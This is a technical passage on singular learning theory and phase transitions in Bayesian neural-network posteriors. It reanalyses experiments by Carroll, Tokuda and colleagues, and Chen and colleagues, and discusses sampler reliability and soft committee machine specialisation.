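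The student also has two hidden units, and its nine weights, including biases, each have a standard normal prior. Carroll sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the current weights as the position of a ball on a surface whose height is minus the log posterior density. The method gives the ball a random push, follows its path in small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point. Carroll used a version that chooses the length of each path automatically. At each value of θ, Carroll averaged the results of four trials of 20,000 samples.

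Carroll's summaries of the experiment give neither the number of observations n nor the noise variance σ². Predicting the switching angle requires at least their ratio, so we can only work backwards from the observed angle to the sample size that would explain it.

### Sorting the samples

Carroll first removes the freedom to rescale each unit by using its effective weight. For unit i, this is |aᵢ|bᵢ, the incoming weight vector multiplied by the absolute value of the outgoing weight (Carroll writes |qᵢ|wᵢ). A unit with outgoing weight 2 and incoming weights (0, 0.5) has effective weight (0, 1), and so does a unit with outgoing weight 0.5 and incoming weights (0, 2).

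Each sample's phase then depends on the lengths of its two effective weights. If both lengths are within ε of 1, the sample is in the two-unit phase. If one length is within ε of 0 and the other is within ε of 2, it is in the one-unit phase. In the plane of effective weights, these conditions describe rings around the origin and a small disc at the origin. A sample with lengths 0.05 and 1.95 is counted in the one-unit phase. A sample with lengths 0.6 and 1.4 is unclassified unless ε is at least 0.4.

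For small θ, the samples fall mostly in the two-unit phase. The one-unit phase overtakes it at θ of about 1.26, when the teacher's weight vectors are still 36 degrees apart. By π/2, the two-unit phase contains almost no samples, which Carroll found more surprising than the switch.

So between 1.26 and π/2 the posterior favours a wrong function, as we would expect from the free energy formula. Carroll claims only that the theory can predict why certain transitions happen in these networks. Predicting where they happen requires a numerical value for the difference in fit.

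### How far one unit is from two

An obvious one-unit approximation to the teacher is

g(x) = 2 ReLU(x₂ sin θ − 1/3).

To find the error of g, write u = x₂ sin θ − 1/3 and v = x₁ cos θ. The teacher is then ReLU(u + v) + ReLU(u − v), and g is 2 ReLU(u). When u is above |v|, both teacher units are on and their sum is 2u, which equals g. When u is below −|v|, all units are off, so the teacher and g are both zero. In between, exactly one teacher unit is on, and the teacher exceeds g by |v| − |u|.

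For a fixed x₁, the error as a function of u is therefore a triangle of height |v| centred on u = 0. The integral of its square is 2|v|³/3. Changing the variable from u back to x₂ divides this by sin θ, and the density of x₂ is 1/2, so the mean square at this x₁ is |v|³/(3 sin θ). The average of |x₁|³ is 1/4. Hence

mean squared gap = cos³θ / (12 sin θ).

This holds as long as the triangle fits inside the square for every x₁, which requires θ above about 1.02. At θ = 1.26 the gap is 0.0025, or about 0.05 in root mean square. As θ approaches π/2, the gap shrinks as the cube of π/2 − θ, for the same reason that splitting a fold adds squared error proportional to δ³.

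With noise variance 1, K is half the mean squared gap, so ΔK = 0.00125. The volume calculation gives Δλ = 3/2 between the two phases, while counting parameters gives 2. By the crossing formula, the posterior should switch at 1.26 if n is about 11,000 for Δλ = 3/2, or about 15,000 for Δλ = 2.

But g is not the best that one unit can do. The teacher is never below g, so a one-unit network can improve by starting to rise a little earlier and then rising less steeply. Minimising the error over its slope, boundary and output bias at θ = 1.26 gives

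0.007 + 1.66 ReLU(x₂ − 0.29),

with a mean squared gap of 0.0016, about a third lower. The posterior will find this improvement, so the formula should use the smaller gap. The table gives both gaps at three angles, and the sample sizes that follow from the smaller one.

| θ | Mean squared gap to g | Gap to the best one-unit network | n at the switch, Δλ = 3/2 | n at the switch, Δλ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
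| 1.10 | 0.0087 | 0.0044 | 5,900 | 8,100 |
| 1.26 | 0.0025 | 0.0016 | 18,000 | 25,000 |
| 1.40 | 0.00042 | 0.00034 | 103,000 | 142,000 |

The angle at which the switch occurs is a rather insensitive measure of the other quantities in the formula. Increasing the sample size from 5,900 to 103,000 observations moves the predicted angle by only 0.3 radians. Changing Δλ from 3/2 to 2 at a fixed sample size moves it by a few hundredths of a radian.

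### The constants again

These sample sizes don't account for Δc, which is large here. At θ = 1.26, both teacher units are on for 24% of the inputs, and exactly one is on for 16%. The data therefore only weakly constrain how the two units divide the slope. Many two-unit settings besides the exact one fit almost equally well, which gives the two-unit phase more volume than Δλ log n allows for.

We can estimate the effect by approximating the posterior in each phase with a normal distribution around that phase's best function. The estimate uses the prior density of the effective weights and biases, and the prior probability of 0.11 that a spare unit is dead. For noise variance 1, it puts even odds at about 7,000 observations, less than half of the 18,000 in the table. The normal approximation is rough because the data only loosely determine a few combinations of the two-unit weights at this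 sample size, but the correction is too large to ignore.

Only n/σ² matters, so if the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, the sample size of 7,000 would fall to 70. Both are ordinary sample sizes for such an experiment, so the observed angle is compatible with the calculation. This is weak confirmation, because nearly any angle below π/2 would match some sample size. Testing the location of the switch would require fixing n/σ² beforehand, or repeating the experiment at several sample sizes and checking that the angle changes as in the table.

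Such a test would also need many data sets. By the same estimate, the log odds between the phases change by about 35 per radian near the switch. The difference in log likelihood between the phases has a standard deviation of about 3.4 across data sets, so the switching angle for a single data set would typically differ from the average by about 0.1 radians. Four trials are too few to determine the value 1.26 to three figures.

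### What the rings leave out

Carroll acknowledges that fixed rings sort the samples imperfectly and that the share of unclassified samples rises at intermediate angles. The calculation above suggests that one reason is the fixed centre of the one-unit ring at length 2, which is correct at π/2 but too long at an angle of 1.26, where the best one-unit network has length 1.66. With 7,000 observations and unit noise, the posterior keeps the length within about 0.1 of 1.66, so if ε is 0.2, most one-unit samples fall outside that ring.

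Some two-unit samples are missed too. Their lengths are centred on 1 at every angle, as they should be, but each length varies by about 0.2 because the data only loosely determine how the slope is divided. The one-unit phase still loses more samples at any given ε.

Dead units add to the loss, because their effective weights need not be small. Among dead units drawn from the prior, about 18% have an effective weight shorter than 0.1, and about 44% shorter than 0.3. The rest lie outside the disc at the origin even though they compute nothing. They are not a marginal group, because the one-unit phase has its smallest learning coefficient at dead units.

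The outlier check may also remove well-fitting samples because of the sign of an outgoing weight. Both of the teacher's outgoing weights are 1, and Carroll reasons that any sample with a negative outgoing weight will fit badly and that the check will remove it. That is true if the unit is in use, but the sign of a dead unit's outgoing weight doesn't affect the fit. A check based on loss would keep samples in which a dead unit has a negative outgoing weight, while one based on sign would discard half of the samples in which the spare unit is dead.

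All of these errors undercount one-unit samples at angles below π/2, so the posterior probably switches at an angle somewhat below 1.26. The shift may be small, since undercounting the one-unit phase by a factor of ten would move the apparent switch by about 0.07.

At π/2 the rings have a different fault, which contributes to the two-unit phase being empty. The teacher there is 2 ReLU(x₂ − 1/3), and two student units with coinciding boundaries can reproduce it with any effective lengths that add up to 2, such as 1 and 1 or 0.5 and 1.5. Carroll's two-unit phase contains only the nearly equal pairs. If all pairs were equally likely, the phase would include a fraction ε of them, or 10% when ε is 0.1. The prior lowers this share further, because it makes the posterior about 1.4 times as dense at lengths 0.5 and 1.5 as at 1 and 1.

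Strictly, both of Carroll's phases belong to the one-unit phase at this angle. At π/2, the experiment compares a small spare weight with an evenly shared boundary. Coinciding boundaries have λ = 8/3 and dead units have λ = 2, which favours dead units by a factor of about 460 at n = 10,000, ignoring constants. The shared boundary should therefore be rare even without the rings, which make it look rarer still.

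The two regions differ in size, and Carroll suggests that a rigorous comparison of two regions' free energies may require regions of the same size. In the four dimensions of the two effective weight vectors, the two-unit region has volume 16π²ε² and the one-unit region 16π²ε³. With ε = 0.1, the one-unit region is a tenth the size of the other. It still holds most of the classified samples after the switch, so the difference in size favours the result.

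### Does the prior do the work?

A standard normal prior favours small weights, and a network with an idle unit can keep that unit's weights small. Carroll thinks this plausibly contributes to the preference for one unit.

The prior density at the best weights has little effect on the odds between the one-unit and two-unit solutions. For a unit with a given effective weight and bias, the prior density is highest when the outgoing weight has the same length as the vector of incoming weights and bias. The unit's contribution to minus the log prior is then the product of the two lengths. Each teacher unit contributes √(1 + 1/9) = 1.05, so the total for the two-unit solution is 2.11. The total for the best one-unit network at θ = 1.26 is 1.73. The difference of 0.38 changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. At θ = π/2 the difference is zero, because one unit with twice the slope contributes as much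 as two units with coinciding boundaries.

A wider prior should strengthen the preference for one unit. It puts less probability near any particular weight value, and the two-unit phase has more weights that must be near particular values. The probability that a unit is dead doesn't depend on the prior's width. Doubling the prior's standard deviation multiplies the odds in favour of one unit by about four at θ = 1.26, which would lower the θ at which the switch happens by roughly 0.04 radians.

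Carroll tried flatter priors, and the preference for the one-unit phase remained, which agrees with the calculation. But the chains became very unstable and returned samples with very high loss, a sign that they had not converged, and Carroll did not pursue these runs. The evidence on the prior is therefore mostly theoretical.

### Whether the chains can be trusted

The main runs, which used the standard prior, may have had milder versions of the same problem. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo follows the ball's path by the leapfrog method, which alternates small updates of position and momentum. On a smooth surface, the error of one step is proportional to the cube of the step size, so halving the step cuts the error to an eighth. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ReLU Neural Networks is Inefficient* (Dinh, Ho and Nguyen, 2024) proves that the kink in ReLU can make the error proportional to the step size,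 in which case halving the step only halves the error. Larger errors make the sampler less efficient because more proposals are rejected, and the paper confirms this loss of efficiency in simulations and on a real data set.

Rejection keeps the method correct in the long run, so the problem Dinh and colleagues describe would slow a chain without biasing it. The slowness still matters here, because the aim is to estimate the share of time a chain spends in each phase, and that estimate is unreliable until the chain has moved between the phases many times. To go from one unit to two, the chain must first activate a dead or nearly inactive unit and then turn it towards the teacher's second boundary, passing through settings that may fit no better than the one it left.

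Equivalent solutions make sampling harder. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) reports that symmetries are known to slow sampling, but that only a few papers have studied them systematically in this setting. In Carroll's network, swapping the units is harmless because the phase is the same for either order. The rescaling curves cause more trouble because some of the sampler's moves run along them without changing the function.

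*From Global to Local* (2025) argues that work on large networks should aim to sample the posterior near a given solution instead of over the whole weight space, partly because global convergence has no theoretical guarantee. Local sampling is not enough here, because a sampler that describes each phase perfectly but never moves between them would give no information about which phase holds more mass.

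Four trials allow a crude check of whether the chains move between phases. If every chain stayed in the phase it started in, each would contribute a share of 0 or 1, and the average could only be 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1, apart from the effect of unclassified samples. A more convincing check would start some chains at the two-unit solution and others at the one-unit solution, using the same data, and see whether both groups reach the same shares. At 1.26 the shares could differ for a long time. At π/2 this is less likely, because a chain can reach the one-unit function from the shared boundary by moving slope from one unit to the other without worsening the fit.

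### Three units, pointing in or out

In Carroll's second experiment the competing phases use the same number of hidden units. The teacher has three, with weight vectors (½, √3/2), (−ϑ, 0) and (½, −√3/2) and all biases −1/3. The student has three as well. When ϑ = 1 the weight vectors sum to zero, so orientation reversal applies to all three units:

Σ ReLU(bᵢ·x − 1/3) = −1 + Σ ReLU(1/3 − bᵢ·x).

The units on the left point outward from a triangle around the centre of the square, and those on the right point into it.

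Both solutions are exact at ϑ = 1, but the posterior puts more mass on the outward-pointing one. As ϑ increases, the reversed solution stops being exact, and Carroll finds no posterior samples near it once ϑ reaches about 2. Carroll calls this a second-order transition, in which a phase disappears, whereas at θ = 1.26 in the first experiment, most of the posterior mass moves from one phase to another.

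Since both solutions have λ = 5, the preference at ϑ = 1 has to come from the constants, and two of them are easy to find. The reversed solution needs an output bias of −1, which the standard normal prior makes less probable by a factor of e^(−1/2), or 0.61. The reversed units are also on for more of the square. The middle unit, for example, is on for a third of the inputs when it points outward and two thirds when it points inward. More data then constrain its weights, and, taken by itself, it has 5.7 times less volume available. (The three units overlap, so the factors for separate units can't simply be multiplied.)

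This also explains why Carroll noticed, in a simpler example, that widening the range of inputs reduces the disadvantage of the reversed solution. With inputs between −3 and 3, the boundaries are close to the centre relative to the size of the square, so each unit is on for nearly half the inputs whichever way it points. The factor for the middle unit then drops from 5.7 to about 1.7.

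## Posterior sampling as the sample size grows

Carroll changed the teacher but not the number of observations. Changing n or the noise while keeping the true function fixed tests the crossing formula more directly. The two main simulations that do this use networks somewhat different from the tanh and ReLU networks above. One has Gaussian bumps as hidden units, and the other has its ReLUs at the output.

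### From no bumps to two

Tokuda, Nagata and Okada (2020), in *Emergent limits of an indirect measurement from phase transitions of inference*, simulated networks with one input that compute

f(x) = Σ aₖ exp(−ρₖ(x − μₖ)²/2).

Each hidden unit is a bump with non-negative height aₖ, centre μₖ and sharpness ρₖ. In the main example, the true function has two bumps of height 5, centred at −0.25 and 0.25. Each has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so their sum looks like a single peak.

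Tokuda and colleagues lowered the noise in about 400 steps over twenty powers of ten, and at each step compared the free energies of networks with zero, one and two bumps. The network with no bumps has the lowest free energy when the noise is high. As the noise falls, the one-bump network has the lowest, and then the two-bump network. They calculated these free energies from the average error instead of actual data. They also drew two data sets of 101 points, one at a noise level from the one-bump range and one from the two-bump range. The free energy was lowest for the one-bump network on the first data set and for the two-bump network on the second.

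These results also describe what happens as n grows. *Intrinsic regularization effect in Bayesian nonlinear regression scaled by observed data* (Tokuda, Nagata and Okada, 2020) shows that when the inputs are many and evenly spaced, the choice of network typically depends only on n/σ².

The closer together the true bumps are, the more data the posterior needs before it changes from one bump to two, and if they coincide it never changes. A single bump can approximate two slightly separated ones by becoming lower and wider. If the centres are 2δ apart, the remaining error is only of order δ⁴, and ΔK is of order δ⁸. Ignoring the logarithm, halving a small separation should then require about 256 times as much data. The same calculation gives a factor of about 16 for two tanh units without biases and about 8 for Carroll's ReLU teacher.

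### Reading λ from the scatter of the error

Tokuda and colleagues measured the variance of nK across posterior samples, which they call the Bayes specific heat, to see how a two-bump network uses its spare bump. Comparing separate networks doesn't show this. If the volume with K below ε shrinks as ε^λ, nK follows a gamma distribution under the posterior, and its mean and variance both equal λ.

In the two-bump network, this variance is about 1.5 at noise levels between the two transitions, as it would be in a network with only one bump. At very low noise it is 3, which is half the number of weights, as in a regular model.

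Tokuda and colleagues list three ways for the two-bump network to compute a one-bump function. The bumps can coincide, one can have zero height, or one can miss all the inputs because it is too narrow or too far away. Volume calculations like the earlier ones give λ = 2 for the first two cases and λ = 3/2 for the third. The measured value of 1.5 therefore suggests that the spare bump mostly misses the inputs, much as a spare ReLU unit is mostly dead.

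The variance of nK peaks at the transition because samples come from both phases. When the two phases are equally likely, the gap between their average values of nK adds a quarter of its square to the variance. In the earlier tanh example with a crossing near n = 1,000 and Δλ = 3/4, the gap is 4.4, so the variance would rise to about 6.5, compared with 1.25 and 2 in the separate phases. Such a peak can be used to detect a transition without a rule for counting units.

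With real data, the variance at the true noise level differs between data sets by an amount that does not shrink as n grows. These differences shrink only if the assumed noise variance is at least about log n times the true one.

### Pentagons and hexagons

The pentagon and hexagon network of Chen and colleagues computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), and only one of its six inputs is nonzero at a time. The matrix W has two rows and one column per input, so we can draw each column as an arrow in the plane. In the pentagon phase, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input.

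The network has two linear hidden units and uses both whether the arrows form a pentagon or a hexagon. The number of vertices is the number of inputs it represents, not the number of hidden units it uses. In the pentagon phase, the sixth output closely resembles a dead unit. It has a negative bias and never switches on, so its bias and the two entries of its column are free to vary. These three free directions lower λ by 3/2, which is also the difference in λ between one and two units in the ReLU network with two inputs.

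Chen and colleagues assigned each posterior sample to a phase by counting the positive biases and the corners of the smallest convex shape that contains all the arrows. They sampled with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. For each n they drew ten data sets, and for each data set they ran six chains from random starting points, keeping 3,000 samples in total.

The pentagon holds most of the posterior until somewhere between n = 600 and n = 700, and the hexagon does after that. The predicted switch was at n = 601. The formula gives odds of about 6 to 1 in favor of the pentagon at n = 500 and in favor of the hexagon at n = 700.

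By n = 1,000 the formula gives odds of 1,700 to 1, so fewer than two of 3,000 samples should be pentagons. But every chain still visited other phases, so the change is more gradual than predicted. Differences between data sets could explain this.

How closely the predicted crossing matches the observed one depends on whether the sampler's likelihood included a factor of ½. The likelihood that Chen and colleagues state has this factor in front of the squared error, but the loss in their crossing calculation does not. If the sampler used the stated likelihood, the formula should predict a crossing near n = 1,320, about twice the observed value. If the sampler used the loss without the ½, the prediction remains 601.

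They repeated the experiment with fewer inputs. With four inputs, a square reproduces the data exactly and holds most of the posterior at every n, as expected. With five inputs, the posterior moves from squares to pentagons as n grows, again in the predicted order. The sample size at which it moves is a weaker test here, because the loss is not analytic at the squares and λ there ranges from 4 to 5.5 depending on the direction of approach. With the prior's contribution included, the predicted crossing could be anywhere from about 190 to 380 observations.

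### Sampled values of λ

Chen and colleagues knew the exact λ for three of the six-input configurations, so they could check Lau and colleagues' sampling estimator against it. The estimator runs noisy gradient descent around a chosen weight setting, with a pull back towards that setting and the log likelihood divided by log n. It then estimates λ as the average rise in loss multiplied by n/log n.

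| Configuration | Exact λ | Estimated λ | Standard deviation across chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 7.7 | 0.85 |
| Pentagon with a positive sixth bias | 8.5 | 9.9 | 1.27 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 9.0 | 0.59 |

All three estimates are too high, by 6% to 17%. Errors this large are tolerable when comparing very different configurations, but a transition depends on the difference between two coefficients. The estimates give Δλ = 1.3 instead of 1.5, which would move the predicted crossing from 601 to about 540. Raising or lowering Δλ by one standard deviation would move the crossing to about 910 or 210.

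The estimator can also fail outright. When started from some configurations with higher loss, the chain moved to a configuration with lower loss. The average loss was then below the starting loss, which made the estimate of λ negative. Chen and colleagues discarded chains in which more than 5% of samples had a lower loss than the starting configuration, and chose the step size so that most chains passed this test.

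Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested the same estimator on models whose learning coefficient λ is known. For two-layer linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a bottleneck of width r, λ is r(200 − r)/2. The estimates follow a curve of the right shape, but without its constant term, the fitted curve is about 12% too low at r = 50.

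The estimates were also too low for polynomials of degree d, which are regular models with λ = (d + 1)/2. High powers of x are nearly indistinguishable on the limited interval containing the inputs, so the data barely constrain many combinations of coefficients. This is a likelier cause than Lakkapragada's suggestion that different coefficients can give the same function on such an interval, because two different polynomials always differ somewhere on it. The experiment also used 500 observations for degrees up to 1,000. These can constrain at most 500 combinations of coefficients, which caps the estimate at 250 even where the exact value is about 500.

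None of these tests involves a tanh network, but in the simplest case we can work out the estimator's error without sampling. For a single tanh unit and a true function of zero, K is (ab)² up to a constant and λ is 1/2. With both weights uniform between −1 and 1, a perfect sampler would return approximately

1/2 − 1/(log(n/log n) + 1.96),

which is 0.38 at n = 5,000 and still only 0.42 at a million. The shortfall comes from the logarithm in the volume law, so longer chains would not remove it. Spare tanh units with zero weights produce the same kind of logarithm, and sampled values of λ for networks that waste units may therefore be too low for this reason alone.

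### Chains that stay where they start

When Chen and colleagues increased n to 4,000, their sampler stopped working. Most chains began in the phase with a pentagon and a positive sixth bias and rarely left it, so the share of hexagons mostly reflected where the chains had started.

Barriers between phases grow with n. Suppose the easiest path from one phase to another passes through weights where K is higher by 0.005. The posterior density there is lower by a factor of 150 at n = 1,000 and by 500 million at n = 4,000. As n grows, the free energy formula therefore becomes more accurate but harder to check by sampling.

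Stuck chains can hide a transition, because if they all start in the few-unit phase, they may stay there even at sample sizes well past the point where most of the posterior has moved to the larger phase. They can also create the appearance of a transition when there is none. If more data make chains settle into the larger phase more often early in a run, that phase's share of the chains will rise with n whether or not the posterior has changed.

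Even chains that cross between phases may cross too rarely to give a precise estimate of each phase's share. If two phases have equal shares and the chains make m crossings in total, the estimated share has a standard error of about 1/(2√m). The error is about 0.16 with ten crossings and 0.05 with a hundred, regardless of how many samples are drawn between crossings.

Mathematical guarantees for sampling are of little help for small networks. In *Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling*, McDonald and Barron (2024) note that posteriors of networks with one hidden layer have many peaks, and show how to reduce sampling from them to sampling from distributions with a single peak when the activation is smooth and the outgoing weights are fixed. But the number of incoming weights must exceed a constant times (n/σ²)², where n is the number of observations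 and σ² is the noise variance. Ignoring the constant, a thousand observations with unit noise variance would require a million incoming weights. A network with two inputs and two hidden units has six, counting biases.

### Counting rules that shift with n

A rule for counting units can create a transition even when the sampler works perfectly. One example is the two-unit tanh network with one input and no biases, when the true function needs only one unit. Where the two units are nearly duplicates, K grows as the fourth power of the gap between their incoming weights, so the typical gap shrinks only as n^(−1/4). It might be 0.6 at n = 100 and 0.19 at n = 10,000. With a tolerance of 0.3 on the weights, most samples in this region would count as two units at the smaller n and as one at the larger. The count would drop from two to one, although the posterior favours the same one-unit function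 throughout.

A tolerance on the function is safer, as long as it stays the same at every n. A tolerance on K of about 1/n, which ignores differences that the data could not detect, shrinks as n grows, so the same network can count as one unit at n = 100 and as two at n = 10,000.

The corner-counting rule handles one of these problems well. In the pentagon phase, the sixth arrow can have any length up to 0.53 without affecting the output. The pentagon's sides are 0.95 from the centre, so the arrow stays inside and does not count as a corner. Squares were harder to handle, because their best biases are exactly zero and a tiny disturbance makes some positive. With five inputs, Chen and colleagues therefore counted a square as having a positive bias only if the corresponding arrow was shorter than 0.5.

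They also checked the rule by plotting the samples in two dimensions, with similar networks close together, and inspecting networks from each cluster. Above n = 400, nearly all samples resembled a known polygon. Below that, many were far from any of them, so the measured shares for smaller n are much less meaningful.

### Exchange Monte Carlo and starts from both phases

Exchange Monte Carlo, also called parallel tempering, helps chains cross barriers by running many copies of the network at once, each with a different assumed noise variance, 1/b. At b = 0 the data have no effect, so the copy samples from the prior and has no barriers to cross. Copies with larger b fit the data more closely. *Simultaneous Estimation of Noise Variance and Number of Peaks* (Tokuda, Nagata and Okada, 2016) used 400 copies for networks of up to five bumps.

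Each round has two steps. First, every copy makes a small random change to its weights and accepts or rejects it in the usual way. This step uses no gradients, so the kink in ReLU causes none of the step errors that slow Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Then neighbouring copies, with b and b′ > b, may swap their weights. If E and E′ are half their mean squared errors, they swap with probability

min(1, exp(n(b′ − b)(E′ − E))).

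A swap always happens if it moves the better-fitting weights to the copy with lower assumed noise. Worse-fitting weights can move there too if the difference is small. In Tokuda and colleagues' set-up, b increases by about 7% from one copy to the next. If two phases differ by 4.4 in nbE, as in the tanh example, an unfavourable swap succeeds about 73% of the time. Weights stuck in one phase can therefore move to a copy with high assumed noise, change phase there and move back.

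Tokuda and colleagues cite work by Nagata and others in which this method gave more accurate estimates than reversible jump sampling, which adds and removes units during the run. The method can still fail if a phase occupies so little of the prior that the high-noise copies almost never reach it.

The copies also provide the free energy. Averaging exp(−n(b′ − b)E) over the samples at b gives the ratio of the marginal likelihoods at b′ and b, up to a known factor for the noise. Multiplying these ratios, starting from the prior, gives the marginal likelihood at any noise level. This makes it possible to compare a one-unit and a two-unit network using separate runs, without any chain having to cross between them.

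Treating the copies with low assumed noise as if they had seen more data can create another false transition. Tokuda and colleagues generated 301 observations from three bumps with a noise variance of 0.01. When they estimated the variance along with the number of bumps, they got 0.0097 and three bumps. When they instead varied the assumed variance on the same data, the preferred number of bumps tended to rise as the variance fell. If the assumed variance is too low, extra bumps fit the noise well enough to outweigh their added complexity, whereas more observations would have averaged that noise out.

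Starting half the chains in each phase is a check that takes less computation and works with any sampler. With two phases, chains that start in the one-unit phase will on average overestimate its share, and chains that start in the two-unit phase will underestimate it, so the true share lies between the two averages. If one group gives 90% and the other 15%, the run gives almost no information about which phase the posterior favours. If they give 62% and 58%, the main remaining doubts are how the samples were counted and whether there is a third phase that neither group reached.

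## Statistical physics of student–teacher networks with many inputs

The networks sampled so far had at most six inputs. Since the 1990s, physicists have studied the opposite case, in which a network has a few hidden units and a very large number of inputs d. The number of observations n grows in proportion to d, so the number of observations per weight stays fixed. A few numbers then describe the whole posterior, and we can calculate the ratio n/d at which it changes, including the constant factors.

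### From many weights to a few overlaps

The standard model is the soft committee machine, a two-layer network without biases whose outgoing weights all stay at 1/√h:

f(x) = (1/√h) Σ g(wᵢ·x/√d),

where g is the activation function and the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, give the teacher h units too, with perpendicular weight vectors. Every weight vector has length √d, so no student unit can have zero weights.

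The overlap of two weight vectors is their dot product divided by d. It is 1 if they are equal and 0 if they are perpendicular. When d is large, the sums wᵢ·x/√d follow a joint normal distribution whose covariances are the overlaps, so the student's error depends only on the overlaps. Oostwal and colleagues reduce these to three: R between a student unit and its own teacher unit, S between a student unit and any other teacher unit, and Q between two student units.

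Let E be half the mean squared error on new inputs. The volume of weight settings with given overlaps is proportional to exp(ds), where s is half the logarithm of the determinant of the matrix of all overlaps. The free energy is then

free energy / d = αhE − s, with α = n/(σ²hd).

Here α is the number of observations per weight, divided by the noise variance σ² that the student assumes. The data actually contain no noise. The values of R, S and Q that minimise this expression describe nearly all of the posterior.

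The formula is exact only at high temperature, the physicists' term for large σ². In this limit n grows along with σ², so that α stays fixed. Each observation then has very little effect, and sampling fluctuations average out. Since αhdE equals nK(w), taking this limit is the same simplification as replacing the posterior by φ(w) exp(−nK(w)).

### The unspecialised state is not a set of duplicates

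When α is small, R equals S, so every student unit carries the same mixture of all the teacher units. With many hidden units, each of these overlaps is about 1/h. The student's weight vectors then add up to roughly the same vector as the teacher's, which means that the student has learned the linear part of the teacher's function but none of its individual units. Specialisation is the change to R ≠ S, where each student unit has a teacher unit of its own. (Swapping student units leaves the function unchanged, so the posterior contains every possible matching equally. R and S describe one of them.)

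Unspecialised units all have the same average weights, but in any single posterior sample their weight vectors are almost perpendicular to each other. The overlap Q between two units would be 1 if they were duplicates, whereas Oostwal and colleagues find that it is of order 1/h² in large ReLU networks. Even for two ReLU units, minimising the free energy gives a Q of only about 0.1 just before the transition. The units share a small component along the teacher's vectors and differ in the many other directions. A sample therefore uses all h units in both the unspecialised and specialised states, so specialisation changes what the units compute without changing the effective hidden-unit count.

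### Sigmoidal units jump, ReLU units barely do

Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr (1998), in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, minimised this free energy for the sigmoidal activation erf(x/√2), which is very similar to tanh. Oostwal and colleagues repeated the calculation and also did it for ReLU. The table gives the values of α at which the posterior changes.

| Activation | Hidden units h | Specialised state appears | Specialised state takes over | Unspecialised state becomes unstable |
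|---|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoidal | 2 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| sigmoidal | 5 | 44.3 | 46.6 | 62.8 |
| sigmoidal | many | 61.0 | 69.1 | 4πh |
| ReLU | 2 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| ReLU | 10 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| ReLU | many | 2π | 2π | 2π |

When the three values coincide, R − S grows continuously from zero, as the square root of the distance from the transition, and when they differ, it jumps. Oostwal and colleagues say in their abstract that the jump occurs with more than three sigmoidal units, but in their results, as in those of Biehl and colleagues, it also occurs with exactly three. The values for the two activations are not comparable because they depend on how each activation is scaled.

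The contrast is easy to derive for large h. Write D for R − S. The free energy per weight is then αE − ½ log(1 − D²), apart from a constant, so a small amount of specialisation costs D²/2 in volume. What it gains in fit depends on the activation:

- For ReLU, E ≈ 0.091 − D²/(4π). The gain is also proportional to D², and it exceeds the cost as soon as α passes 2π. Specialisation can therefore start from arbitrarily small values.
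- For the sigmoidal activation, E ≈ 0.015 − D³/(24π). When D is small, D³ is much smaller than D², so a little specialisation never pays. The posterior has to jump to a state that is already well specialised, with D about 0.76.

With only two units, exchanging R and S just relabels the student's units, so the free energy cannot contain a D³ term, which is why two sigmoidal units specialise continuously.

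The ReLU transition is not quite continuous with three or more hidden units, although Oostwal and colleagues describe it as continuous at every width. Expanding their free energy around D = 0 gives a small D³ term at these widths, which should make D jump by about 0.05 or less. The jump shrinks to about 0.03 at ten units and to zero as h grows, so it would be hard to see in their learning curves. ReLU networks still differ from sigmoidal ones, but at finite widths above two the difference is that their jump is tiny rather than large.

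ReLU gains a D² term because its second derivative, averaged over normally distributed inputs, is not zero, whereas for an odd function such as erf this average is zero. *Solution space and storage capacity of fully connected two-layer neural networks* (2024) finds the same division for networks fitted to random labels, but erf(x) + 0.05x² is an exception. Its average is nonzero and a continuous transition would come at a data ratio of 7.09, but a discontinuous transition occurs first, at 3.57. In the student–teacher setting, Richert, Straat and colleagues (2023) find continuous transitions for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is not convex, so neither ReLU's kink nor its convexity is necessary for a continuous transition. Mixing in even a small amount of erf makes the transition discontinuous.

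ReLU networks also have a second specialised state, in which R is below S. Each student unit points away from its teacher unit, as in Carroll's orientation reversal, and the other units together supply the missing linear function. With many hidden units, the two states have the same error and the same free energy.

### Lower temperatures

For large h, two papers drop the high-temperature assumption by using the replica method, a non-rigorous technique that averages the free energy over data sets using copies of the network. In *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*, Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik find that the transition is still discontinuous for sigmoidal units. As σ² goes to zero, the student switches from poor to perfect predictions at one observation per weight.

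Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, find that the ReLU transition stays continuous, and that it occurs at

n/(hd) = 2πσ² + (π − 2)/2.

The high-temperature formula gives only the first term. At σ² = 1 the error is small, with the transition at 6.28 observations per weight instead of 6.85. At σ² = 0.01 the formula gives 0.06 instead of 0.63. The type of transition stays the same at low temperature, but the formula no longer predicts its location accurately. Afanah and Rosenow did not check whether their solution is stable when the copies can differ from one another.

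The simulations used small networks at moderate temperatures. Biehl and colleagues sampled students with 50 inputs and two or four sigmoidal units at σ² = 1.25. The measured overlaps formed a single group at low α and two groups at high α, as predicted. Oostwal and colleagues used 50 inputs, four units and σ² = 1. They started each run slightly biased toward one of the two competing states and measured the error once it had settled. The two ReLU states had very similar errors, while the errors of the specialised and unspecialised sigmoidal states were far apart. These results confirm that the states exist, but they don't show how much of the posterior each one holds, because the runs were too short to move between them.

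### What the posterior contains and what algorithms find

After a discontinuous transition, the unspecialised state remains locally stable even though most of the posterior has moved to the specialised state. For ten sigmoidal units, this move happens at an α below 70, but the unspecialised state remains a local minimum of the free energy until α reaches about 126. As h grows, the amount of data needed to move the posterior is proportional to hd, while the amount needed to eliminate the unspecialised state is proportional to h²d.

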